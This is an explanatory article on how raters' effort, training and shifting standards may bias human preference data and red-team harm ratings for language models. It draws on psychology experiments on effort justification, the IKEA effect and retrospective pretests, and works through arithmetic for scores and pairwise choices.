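# How Raters' Effort and Training Bias Human Feedback and Red-Team Ratings of AI

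## What a rating measures and how a rater's history can alter it

Human feedback on AI consists of people's judgments about a system's outputs, such as that one answer is better than another or that a reply deserves four points out of five. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay for these judgments in bulk. The people who supply them, called raters, often have a history with the system. Some have spent weeks correcting or attacking it, others wrote examples used to train it, and many have had some training in how to judge. Psychologists have found that working on something can change how much people value it. If the same holds for work on an AI system, a rating reflects the rater's past as well as the output.

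### What developers use ratings for

One use of ratings is to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, called labellers in this work, compare outputs, and their recorded choices are the preference data. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer, then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers use this indirect method because nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

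The other use is to judge how safe a system is. In red teaming, testers try to make a system produce harmful or faulty output so that the developer can fix the faults. Somebody then has to decide whether the output was harmful. Studies usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successes, which depends heavily on the judge's threshold for success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 stored replies from two of Meta's Llama models. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found success rates of 4.2% against one model and 5.0% against the other, while the automated judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted but 1.3% if only a 5 did. If all of a rater's scores drift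 by two points, the result changes as much as it would if a researcher moved the threshold by two points.

A single exercise can produce both human feedback and red-team ratings. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk an AI assistant into behaving badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model. After the conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4. The instructions did not define "harmful", so workers used their own standards to judge the results of their own effort.

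### Scores and choices

The workers' two tasks correspond to the two main forms of rating. For an absolute score, a rater places one output on a scale, such as giving an answer about removing a wine stain 4 out of 5. For a pairwise choice, the rater compares two outputs and picks the better one, such as choosing that answer over one that recommends hiding the stain under a rug. Developers commonly train on pairwise choices, according to Lambert. When raters also mark how strongly they prefer the winner, developers often discard that information and train only on which output won.

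Asking raters to choose between items is attractive because people use rating scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5, and the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Three panels of five judged different paintings, so some of that spread may come from the paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more when they compared the same paintings in pairs. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores.

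A rater's choice between two answers does not always match the difference between their separate scores. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports an experiment in which raters scored answers singly and also with two answers in view. The two procedures gave inconsistent results in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because raters attend to different qualities when they see a second answer beside the first.

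### Effort, standards and leniency

Effort justification is people's tendency to value something more because they worked or suffered for it. The usual explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to have worked hard for a poor result, and they ease the discomfort by thinking better of the result.

Response shift is a change in a person's rating standard, which makes ratings from before and after the change hard to compare. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, say that it occurs whenever a change in what is being rated does not fully explain the change in the ratings. They give the example of a patient who rates his back pain 5 out of 10, then has an attack of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain 3 because his idea of a 10 has changed. A labeller's standard may well shift in a similar way after reading two hundred dreadful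 answers. Researchers sometimes look for response shift with a retrospective pretest, which asks people after training how they would now rate their state before it.

Leniency is a rater's tendency to give higher scores than others to everything. Measurement specialists usually model its opposite, severity, as a separate term. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies such a model to ratings of hate speech. The log-odds that a rater moves up from one response category to the next equal the hatefulness of the comment, minus the difficulty of the survey question, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that category. In this setting, a severe rater needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful.

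The investment effect is the extra favour or disfavour that raters show a system because they have worked on it or been trained in it, when the outputs are equally good. The term does not specify a cause. Effort justification is one possible cause of higher ratings. Frustration could lower them, since someone who has corrected the same mistake for a fortnight may start to mark the system down. In red teaming, the effort goes into attacking the system, so testers who overvalue their own work will overstate the harm they caused and make the system look worse than it is.

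### What else could raise the scores

Suppose that people who have worked with a system rate it half a point higher than people who have not. The difference may come from better outputs rather than bias, since people who know a system well tend to write clearer requests and get better answers, and a system may improve after someone corrects it. The higher rating is a bias only if the quality of the outputs is the same for both groups. The simplest way to ensure this is to have both groups rate the same stored outputs.

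Even then, the experienced raters may have learned something true. Wan and colleagues found that raters can apply a written rule for judging harm only as far as their own knowledge allows. A rater with programming experience can tell whether a piece of code would work, yet may accept a made-up claim about the history of an unfamiliar country as plausible. Someone who has used a system for a month may also spot strengths or faults that a newcomer misses in the same text. Because real learning should bring scores closer to an independent check of quality, such a check can separate learning from bias where stored outputs cannot.

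Selection is a separate problem, because people who like a system tend to stay in a study of it and people who dislike it tend to leave. Ganguli and colleagues let their workers decide whether to take on further tasks, and about 50 of roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks. Those figures are not evidence that the prolific workers rated differently, but anyone who compared veterans' scores with newcomers' would be comparing different kinds of people as well as different amounts of work.

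A rater may also have expected the system to be good before starting work, perhaps because of the maker's name. If such people then volunteer for more work, their expectations explain both their effort and the high scores they give. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they faced, which removes expectations about a particular model but not beliefs about AI in general.

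Pay and the wish to please the researcher can also affect ratings. Most of the workers in Anthropic's exercise earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each completed set of five conversations. Paying per set does not itself reward workers for claiming success, but a worker who hopes for more tasks might still report the result that the employer seems to want. However, if people inflate the value of a result to justify their hard work, generous pay should reduce that inflation because it already justifies the work.

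Random assignment to work or no work controls for selection and prior expectation, at least if few people drop out afterwards. It doesn't control for learning, and it may even make participants more eager to please, since an hour of work on a system can give them a fair idea of what the researcher hopes to hear.

### Which parts of a score cancel

A simple model keeps these influences apart:

score = output quality + rater's leniency + investment effect + noise

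"Quality" here means whatever the instructions ask the rater to judge, so in red teaming it may be harmfulness. The investment effect is zero except for the system on which the rater worked. Take a rater with a leniency of 0.3 points and an investment effect of 0.5, and ignore the noise:

| Output | Quality | Leniency | Investment effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output of the system she worked on | 3.0 | +0.3 | +0.5 | 3.8 |
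| Second output of the same system | 2.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | 3.3 |
| Output of a rival system | 3.0 | +0.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

Her leniency affects every row equally, so it cancels when we subtract one of her scores from another. The investment effect also cancels between the two outputs of her own system, whose scores differ by 0.5, as their qualities do. It does not cancel when either output is compared with the rival's, because the rival's score has no investment effect. Her system's first output therefore scores half a point higher than the rival's, although the two are equally good, and its second output ties with the rival's, although the rival's is half a point better.

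A rater's leniency cancels only when the same person judges both outputs. If one rater scores system A and another scores system B, a difference between the raters looks like a difference between the systems. Training on raw scores has the same weakness. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on reward models, shows that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes neither the ranking of those responses nor the loss that training on pairs minimises. It also shows that training a model to reproduce the ratings themselves pulls it towards the raters' own scoring level for each prompt.

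Some raters spread their scores widely and others bunch them in the middle, so the model in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a study built on clinicians' scores, gives each rater a slope as well as an offset. Subtracting one of a rater's scores from another removes the offset but not the slope, so it preserves the order of the two outputs but not the size of the gap between them. A rater's severity can also vary with what is being judged, as it does in an investment effect. Statistical models commonly treat severity as constant, an assumption that *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes as possibly unrealistic when raters are biased for or against particular cases.

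### From a difference in value to a share of choices

For pairwise choices one needs a rule that turns a difference in value into a chance of winning. The Bradley-Terry model, which developers commonly use to fit reward models, provides one through the logistic function:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

If the rater values A and B equally, each is chosen 50% of the time. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the rater has an investment effect of 0.4 in favour of A's system, now measured in log-odds rather than points on a five-point scale. The difference in value is then 0.4. Since e^−0.4 is about 0.67, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 0.60. The favoured system gets about 60% of the choices, and the extra ten percentage points come from the investment effect rather than better quality.

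A rival that is better by 0.4 wins only half the time against the favoured system, and one that is better by 0.2 loses 55% of the time. If the rival is better by 2, the favoured system's share of wins rises only from 12% to 17%. The effect therefore does the most harm when systems are similar in quality, which is when developers most need a careful comparison.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, use a formula with the same structure, in which a judge's "affinity" for a model is added to that model's ability. Their judge was GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and they estimated its affinity for OpenAI's models at 0.411. This is very close to the 0.4 above, but the match is weak evidence because the estimate has no confidence interval and is for a language model, not a human rater. The ability estimates for OpenAI's models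 also rose after the researchers corrected for all the biases together, although removing favouritism alone should have lowered them. The formula is more useful here than the number, as is the paper's warning that collecting more comparisons under the same procedure only narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

Adding raters with no history dilutes the effect but doesn't remove it. If a quarter of the raters have the 0.4 effect and the rest have none, the pool picks the favoured system about 52.5% of the time, and collecting more choices doesn't change that rate. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a similar argument about raters who work under stress, though they offer it as a hypothesis and have no data on raters. They argue that a persistent bias in one direction remains even when independent variations average out over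 many labels. In their worked example, a shift in the preference rate from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the reward gap between two responses.

### When the effect depends on the output

This arithmetic treats the investment effect as the same for every output of the favoured system, which may be the weakest part of the model. Suppose a labeller has spent a month writing sample answers in short numbered steps and has come to like answers that resemble her own. The system gives two equally good replies, one in steps and one in paragraphs, and only the one in steps gets an extra 0.4. She picks it about 60% of the time, even though both replies came from the same system and the data include no rival.

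A response shift can have the same result. Vanier and colleagues list several ways a standard may change. If a rater only recalibrates the scale, the change acts like leniency and cancels out when she judges both outputs in the same sitting. If training instead changes which qualities matter most to her, so that caution now outweighs completeness, the change favours some outputs over others and does not cancel out.

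Surface features can influence raters. In an experiment described in *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs of different quality, and returning raters then judged 300 matched pairs in which the researchers had reversed which output was longer. Raters had picked the better output more often than chance, and the researchers estimated that about 66% of that margin was associated with length. A preference for length may be unrelated to effort, but one that came from effort would enter the data in the same way. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, found that relative feedback amplifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. If human raters behave similarly, comparing outputs will remove leniency but tend to strengthen a preference for the familiar.

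## Early experiments on effort and liking

In the best-known experiment on effort justification, *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, Aronson and Mills (1959) studied why people who suffer to get into a club tend to think highly of it. To rule out the explanation that only people who badly want to join will put up with a harsh initiation, they randomly assigned 63 college women to a severe initiation, a mild one or none, with 21 in each condition. All the participants judged the same recording, so differences in quality cannot explain differences in their ratings.

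### The dull discussion

Each woman came to join a group that was supposedly discussing the psychology of sex over an intercom from separate rooms. In two of the conditions, the experimenter told her that she first had to pass an "embarrassment test" by reading aloud to him. In the severe version she read twelve obscene words and two vivid descriptions of sex from novels, while in the mild version she read five words such as "virgin" and "petting". Everyone who took the test passed. The experimenter also said that the test was new and that the existing members had never taken it, so that a woman would not like them more for having gone through the same thing.

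She then listened through headphones to a recording that she believed was a live conversation. In it, three students talked haltingly about the sexual behaviour of lower animals, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. Aronson and Mills describe it as "one of the most worthless and uninteresting discussions imaginable". Afterwards she rated the discussion on nine scales and the people in it on eight, each from 0 to 15.

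| Initiation | Discussion (out of 135) | Participants (out of 120) | Total (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 89.9 | 166.7 |
| Mild | 81.8 | 89.3 | 171.1 |
| Severe | 97.6 | 97.7 | 195.3 |

The severe initiation raised the total by 24.2 points over the mild one, or about 1.4 points per scale (roughly 0.7 standard deviations). This estimate is imprecise because the study included so few women, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 3 to 45 points. The mild initiation made almost no difference compared with no initiation. The printed total for the women with no initiation is 3.4 points lower than the sum of its two parts, but using the sum would not change the pattern.

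Ratings of the discussion rose more than ratings of the speakers. Aronson and Mills offer two explanations. All the women may have been reluctant to criticise fellow students, or the women who had suffered may have had more need to excuse the discussion than the speakers, because it was the discussion that had disappointed them.

### Dissonance and its rivals

Aronson and Mills had predicted the result from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it uncomfortable to hold two conflicting beliefs and try to reduce the discomfort. A woman in the severe condition knows that she went through something unpleasant to join a group that she then finds boring. She can ease the conflict by deciding that the test wasn't so bad or that the discussion was better than it sounded. Reading obscenities aloud to a stranger is hard to dismiss, so she revises her opinion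 of the discussion. A woman who read out "petting" can easily dismiss the test, so she doesn't need to revise her opinion.

On this account, a little effort may have no effect on liking, because people can dismiss it. Ten minutes of easy labelling may be closer to the mild initiation than to the severe one, so it may not affect how raters judge.

Other explanations also fit the ratings. The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* discusses relief, contrast and intrigue. A woman might have felt so relieved after the test that she liked whatever came next, or the discussion might have seemed pleasant compared with the ordeal. The obscene passages might also have led her to expect livelier meetings later. Another possibility is that she was proud of passing a hard test and extended some of that pride to the group.

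Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in a replication also called *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, changed the design to separate some of these accounts. They replaced the reading with electric shocks, which gave the women no reason to expect racy discussions. Some women received the shocks as a condition of joining the group, while others received them in what appeared to be an unrelated experiment. Relief and contrast predict that severe shocks will make the discussion more attractive in both groups, while dissonance predicts this only for women who suffered in order to join. The results matched the dissonance prediction.

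Their comparison is close to the one that matters for AI ratings. Relief or contrast would make a rater more lenient toward any system she saw next, whereas dissonance would produce an investment effect.

However, research on animals gives contrast some support. *Contrast and the justification of effort*, a paper in an experimental psychology journal, notes that animals also seem to value rewards more after high effort, and that researchers have explained this by the contrast between the effort and the signal for food that follows it. Animals presumably don't need to justify a foolish decision, so contrast might contribute to the effect in people too, even if it cannot account for Gerard and Mathewson's result.

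### Boxes, paper frogs and Lego

An initiation involves more suffering than work. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) studied work by asking people to assemble things and then bid for them. They named the effect after the company whose furniture customers assemble at home.

In the simplest experiment, 52 students received a plain black storage box, which some had to assemble and others received already built. Each student then stated the most they would pay for the box. The experimenters drew a random price, and students who had bid at least that much had to buy the box, so an exaggerated bid could cost them money. The builders bid 78 cents on average, compared with 48 cents for the others. They also rated their liking for the box higher, at 3.8 versus 2.5 on a seven-point scale. The boxes were identical, so no one had tailored one to their own taste.

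A second experiment compared builders' bids for their own work with other people's bids. Participants who folded origami frogs or cranes bid 23 cents for their own, while people who had not folded them bid 5 cents for the same objects. Another group bid 27 cents for origami by experts, not significantly more than the builders bid for their own. When the researchers asked 14 more students to guess what the average student would pay for their cranes, the guesses averaged 21 cents, close to the students' own bids of 19 cents. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that the builders did not know they were overvaluing their work. A rater who was similarly unaware could not correct the bias by imagining how a stranger would score the output.

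Norton and colleagues thought that effort would increase liking only if it succeeded. They pointed out that everyone in Aronson and Mills's experiment was allowed to join the group, and that Gerard and Mathewson did not vary success either. So they gave 118 people small Lego sets. Some received a finished model, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. The participants worked in pairs, and each bid on their own set and their partner's.

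| Condition | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already built | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the people who built a set and left it assembled bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. Those who took their sets apart had handled the pieces for longer, so neither time spent nor touch explains the high bids well.

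These bids can also help separate general generosity from favour towards one's own work. Builders bid 16 cents more for their partner's set than people who received finished models did, which resembles leniency. The gap between builders' bids for their own set and their partner's was also 36 cents wider than in the other group, which resembles an investment effect. Individual bids varied widely, so the exact split is uncertain.

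In the last experiment, 39 students worked on the storage box, and the experimenters stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, and those who had to stop bid 59 cents. This comparison is harder to interpret, because an unfinished box is worth slightly less to a buyer, even if finishing it would take little effort. The experiment also lacked a group that did no building, so we can't tell from it whether unfinished work adds a little value or none. The Lego experiment included such a group and is the better evidence that completion matters.

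If completion matters, a labeller who rewrites a poor answer until it works may grow fonder of the result than one who gives up halfway. The importance of success also gives some support to the achievement explanation. Norton and colleagues think that effort justification and the satisfaction of succeeding both contribute.

### When the effort is someone else's

People also use a maker's effort as a clue to quality, a habit that Kruger and colleagues (2004) called the effort heuristic. In one of their experiments, readers thought more highly of a poem if they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than 4. The readers had done no work on the poem themselves, so they had no effort of their own to justify.

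The evidence for this habit is mixed. *The effort heuristic*, from FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists one attempt to repeat two of the experiments. The attempt supported the second experiment but failed to reproduce the first in one sample and gave mixed results in another. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that the inference depends on what people believe good work takes. They exposed some people to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent. Only the first group treated effort as a sign of quality.

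For AI ratings, the difference is whose effort changes the score. A rater may be impressed by a long answer because it looks laborious. This is not an investment effect, because a rater on her first day, who has put in little work of her own, could be impressed for the same reason.

The two effects are harder to separate when the judge is also the maker. Someone who has just folded a paper crane knows how long it took, while a stranger sees only the finished crane. Makers in the origami experiment may have valued their work more partly because they took their effort as a sign of quality. A labeller who has rewritten half of a model's answer also knows how much effort it took, and may judge its quality partly by that effort.

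### How well the findings have held up

The evidence is stronger for self-assembly. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined 45 studies of how effort affects how much people value a product. The average effect was 0.57 standard deviations. Small or negative results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.51). If bids follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.38 means that a randomly chosen builder would outbid a randomly chosen non-builder about 61% of the time.

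That average covers products as different as T-shirts and mobile apps, and the results varied far more than chance would explain. The effect was largest, at 0.75, for physical objects that people assembled without customising them. For digital products without customisation it was 0.29, with an interval that just included zero. Judging a chatbot's answers is closer to the digital case, although a labeller who rewrites answers in her own style is also customising them.

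It is also unclear how much the amount of effort matters. In seven of the studies Pelled collected, participants "made" an object with a 3D printer, which she treats as the lowest level of effort because it involved little more than pressing a button. The average effect in those studies was 0.34, compared with 0.61 in the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Individual replications have had mixed results. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supports the original result and suggests that a feeling of ownership produces it. In *MyPortfolio*, a preregistered experiment by Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022), building a financial portfolio made people more attached to it but did not change how they valued or traded it. Perhaps people find it harder to overvalue something when its worth is given in figures. If so, raters might become attached to a system and still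 score it fairly when they have a clear standard to apply.

There is less evidence on initiations. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated Aronson and Mills's experiment by putting 70 people through a severe or mild initiation. To vary the amount of dissonance, she gave about half of them a reward for completing it, and the effect of severity depended on the reward. Both experiments had similarly small samples, so neither is conclusive.

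The largest test of dissonance, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), studied induced compliance rather than effort. In this paradigm, researchers get people to argue for a view they do not hold and then measure whether their opinions have moved towards it. Across 39 laboratories, 4,898 people wrote essays. Some wrote against their own opinion after a reminder that they were free to refuse, some wrote against it on instruction, and some chose to write about a neutral topic.

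Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change among people who felt free to refuse, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference between the free and instructed writers. However, people who argued against their own view did move towards the position they had argued for, compared with those who wrote on the neutral topic. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, quotes Sleegers as saying that this second result tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. This support is weaker than it sounds, because people who think up arguments may simply persuade themselves. The comparison between free and instructed writers was meant to distinguish dissonance from such explanations.

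The failure weakens the case for the theory that Aronson and Mills used to explain their result, though it does not show that effort has no effect on liking. Other research on the theory has problems too. The experiment on which Vaidis and colleagues based their test had only ten people per condition and reported an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, answered critics of the project by pointing to small samples and a lack of open-science practices across dissonance research. Aronson and Mills's 21 women per condition were typical of the field.

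### Which conditions a paid rater meets

If dissonance is the right explanation, effort should inflate ratings only when the person feels that she chose the effort, the result disappoints her, and quality is subjective enough for her to revise her opinion. Aronson and Mills met all three conditions by telling the women that they were free to decline the test, making the tape as dull as they could, and asking for ratings on scales such as dull to interesting, where no answer could be proved wrong.

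Paid raters meet the first condition only in part. They usually choose to take the job, but the employer normally chooses the tasks. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's red-teaming exercise had more freedom than most because they could decide whether to take on more conversations. Workers who choose to continue have a harder time blaming the company for the time they spend.

Whether raters are disappointed depends on what the system produces. A labeller who spends an hour improving an answer that stays mediocre has more effort to justify than one whose answer turns out well, and so has more reason to decide that the answer is quite good. A red-teamer is disappointed when the model behaves well, and might relieve the disappointment by deciding that a mildly rude reply counts as harmful.

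The standard of quality is often vague enough for a labeller's fondness to affect the rating. Anthropic's instructions did not define "harmful", and "helpful" is not much more precise. But fondness can have little effect when the task is to say whether a program passes its tests.

Each rater may also contribute too little to a model to feel much attachment to it. Norton and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that joint projects may weaken the effect by spreading ownership over many contributors. A labeller whose corrections are combined with thousands of others may not think of the finished model as hers.

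The main reason to expect a weaker effect in raters is that their pay already justifies the work. In the early induced-compliance experiments that Vaidis and colleagues describe, researchers varied the reward because they expected a large payment to prevent a change of opinion and a small one to allow it. Dissonance theory therefore implies that poorly paid raters will show more bias than well-paid raters doing the same work.

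The prediction that payment reduces the effect depends on why the effect occurs. If builders overvalue their work because they are proud of having finished it, being paid gives them no reason to be less proud. In an experiment by Norton and colleagues, students received $5 for taking part, regardless of how well they built, and still bid more for storage boxes they had assembled themselves. This shows that payment does not always remove the effect, but the experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't show whether payment reduced it.

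## How training changes the standard a rater uses

Many raters start a project by reading guidelines, studying examples and practising on sample outputs. This training is meant to change how they judge. If it works, it causes a response shift, and a 4 out of 5 no longer means what it meant before. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1970s when they evaluated training courses by asking people to rate themselves.

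### A workshop that seemed to backfire

*A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) summarises five studies of self-ratings that Howard and colleagues published in 1979. The first study was of an Air Force workshop on communication skills that aimed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the workshop than before it. The researchers learned from interviews that the workshop had changed participants' views of how dogmatic they had been at the start.

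A man who has never thought about how he argues may rate himself as open-minded before a workshop on listening. After some practice there, he notices how rarely he lets anyone finish a sentence. If he improves a little but judges himself much more strictly, his rating will fall, and the workshop will appear to have made him worse.

Howard and colleagues tried to correct the comparison with a retrospective pretest. When they repeated the study, one group rated their own dogmatism before the workshop and again after it. The other group gave both ratings after the workshop, first for how dogmatic they were now and then for how dogmatic they thought they had been before it. The first group reported no change, while 71% of the second group reported becoming less dogmatic. The two groups' ratings of their dogmatism after the workshop did not differ significantly, so the disagreement came from how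 they rated their dogmatism before it.

The retrospective pretest assumes that people apply the same standard to their before and after ratings if they give them close together. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, a qualitative study of how people answer such questions, describes this assumption and argues that the method replaces some biases with others.

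### Two histories behind the same scores

Suppose a new labeller rates her ability to spot invented facts in a chatbot's answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after a training course.

| Rating | When she gives it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretest | Before the course | 6 |
| Retrospective pretest | After the course, about her ability before it | 4 |
| Posttest | After the course, about her ability now | 6 |

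The ordinary gain, the posttest minus the ordinary pretest, is 0. The retrospective gain, the posttest minus the retrospective pretest, is 2. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* explains that researchers estimate the response shift from the difference between the two pretests. Here the shift is −2, which accounts for the whole gap between the two gains.

The course may have worked, and she may have overrated herself before it because she didn't know how convincing an invented citation can look. In that case, by her new standard, she was a 4 before the course and is now a 6.

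Another possibility is that the course taught her nothing. She was a 6 all along, but she assumes the course must have helped and concludes that she used to be worse. In that case, the ordinary pretest was right and the gain of 2 is imaginary.

All three scores are the same in both histories, so we can't use them to work out which is true. We could test this by giving her 20 answers containing known errors before the course and 20 equally hard ones after it. In the first history she might catch 9 errors and then 14, and in the second she would catch about 9 both times.

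### The course that did not work

An experiment with students by Conway and Ross (1984) seems to have produced the second history. Schwarz (2007) describes it in *Retrospective and Concurrent Self-Reports*. The students took a study skills course that the researchers did not expect to work, and it did not improve their skills on any objective measure. Afterwards the students recalled their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time, despite incentives to recall their original answers accurately.

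Schwarz attributes this to how people reconstruct the past. Someone who doesn't clearly remember how good she was starts from how good she thinks she is now, then adjusts for whatever she believes has happened since. A student who believes courses help will therefore lower her estimate of how good she was before the course.

People who see no reason for a change tend to remember the past as too much like the present. In a study that Schwarz cites, chronic pain patients recalled the previous week's pain, and the researchers compared their answers with diaries kept at the time. Patients who were in severe pain when asked overestimated the week's pain, and those in little pain underestimated it. A retrospective rating can exaggerate a change or hide one, depending on whether the person sees a reason for it.

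Effort justification could also explain the students' answers. Aronson and Mills's participants justified their ordeal by thinking better of a dull discussion. Someone who has spent several evenings on a useless course can feel less foolish if she decides that she was much worse before it, and her opinion of her former self is easier to revise than a test result. *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data* (Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen, 2011) lists effort justification among the biases of retrospective pretests, along with the assumption that the course helped and the wish to look improved.

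The experiment with students does not show which of these explanations is correct. A researcher could isolate effort by randomly assigning people to a pleasant or a tedious version of a course with the same content. If the tedious version led people to rate their past selves lower, while both groups did equally well on an independent test, effort justification would be the better explanation. Even then, people might expect more from a course that feels demanding.

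### How much the retrospective pretest can show

Howard and colleagues' later studies answer some of these doubts because they included measures other than self-ratings. In the third, they randomly assigned women to a control group or to groups that practised skills such as assertiveness, and coded the women's responses to eight taped situations before and after. The treatment had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 12 analyses that used the retrospective pretest, but in only 4 of 12 that used the ordinary one. Retrospective gains also correlated more closely with changes in the coded responses than gains from the ordinary pretest did.

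The two pretests differed significantly among the women who took the training but not in the control group. A changed standard would explain this result, but so would the rival explanations, because women in the control group had no course to credit with an improvement and no effort to justify.

The fifth study is harder to explain away. Students on a semester-long course in helping skills interviewed volunteer clients before and after the course. Judges who rated the interviews found that the students had improved. The students' final self-ratings also showed improvement when compared with their retrospective pretests, but no overall effect when compared with their original ratings. When the researchers asked, the students could recall their original ratings almost exactly, but they no longer agreed with them.

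That rules out simple forgetting as the reason for the lower retrospective ratings, but not effort justification, because a student could remember giving herself a 6 and still want to believe she had been a 4. The judges' ratings are the main reason to think the students had really improved.

The retrospective pretest seems to have been more accurate in these studies, while the ordinary pretest was more accurate in Conway and Ross's experiment. So the retrospective pretest seems to work well when a course is effective and to show a false improvement when it isn't, which is a problem if the purpose is to find out whether the course worked. Howard and colleagues advised caution about comparing self-rated gains with objective ones, because differences between two scores can be unreliable.

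The layout of the questionnaire also affects the results. Howard and colleagues had people answer each question about the present and then immediately answer it again about the past, relative to their first answer. Nimon and colleagues compared four designs by going through the class lists of a training programme and assigning people to each design in turn. Measures of the programme's effect were least biased when the present and past questions were on separate forms, and most biased when they were side by side on a single form. Seeing the two answers together may encourage people to make them differ.

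Taking an ordinary pretest can also change later answers. In one of two experiments reported in *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989), 37 hospital employees took communication training, and the pretest clearly affected both their posttest and their retrospective ratings. Researchers need both an ordinary and a retrospective pretest to measure a response shift, so taking the measurements may change the ratings they are trying to compare.

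### Rating outputs instead of oneself

The people in these studies rated themselves, whereas raters of AI judge a system's outputs. This makes a change in standard easier to detect. Nobody can go back and examine a student's skill from last September, but a developer can show a rater the same stored answer before and after training and compare the scores without relying on her memory. If the score drops from 4 to 3, the answer hasn't got worse, and the 3 may be more accurate, for instance if training taught her to check citations and the answer contains an invented one.

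In *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, Nakonezny and Rodgers found moderate evidence of a response shift among people who received the training being evaluated, and they report that explicitly worded points on the rating scale helped reduce it. For AI ratings, a guideline could define a 3 as "correct but leaves out a step the user needs" instead of "average", so that raters have less room to change what a 3 means.

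Training raters with written guidelines helps only with qualities that someone can describe in advance. A guideline can specify how many factual errors lower a rating from 4 to 2, but it is much harder to specify how condescending an answer must be to lose a point.

### Whether the second pass differs from the first

A rater's standard can also shift after training, while she works. Most of the evidence on this comes from annotation, in which people give text or images labels such as "offensive".

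In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested how the layout of a task affects its labels. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone first read a tutorial with definitions and examples. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and each person labelled up to 50 tweets.

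One layout put both questions on a single screen. Two others put them on consecutive screens, in opposite orders. In the last two, annotators answered one question for all their tweets and then went through the same tweets again to answer the other. The share of "yes" answers in the four layouts with separate questions was:

| Question | When annotators answered the other question | Answered first | Answered second | Difference (percentage points) |
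|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Next or previous screen | 29.6% | 28.2% | −1.4 |
| Hate speech | Separate pass through the tweets | 33.5% | 31.8% | −1.7 |
| Offensive language | Next or previous screen | 58.5% | 58.8% | +0.3 |
| Offensive language | Separate pass through the tweets | 59.0% | 54.4% | −4.6 |

Annotators labeled slightly fewer tweets as hate speech when that question came after the one about offensive language, even if it came only one screen later. This could happen without tiredness, since someone who has just called a tweet offensive may feel that she has already objected to it.

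For offensive language, the order mattered only when the questions came in separate passes. That fits fatigue better, but the annotators were also rereading the same tweets, which may have weakened their reaction. The experiment did not test whether annotators label tweets differently later in a pass, so it offers only indirect evidence about drift.

Question order made a larger difference in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The difference was 7.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for much the same change in the later study.

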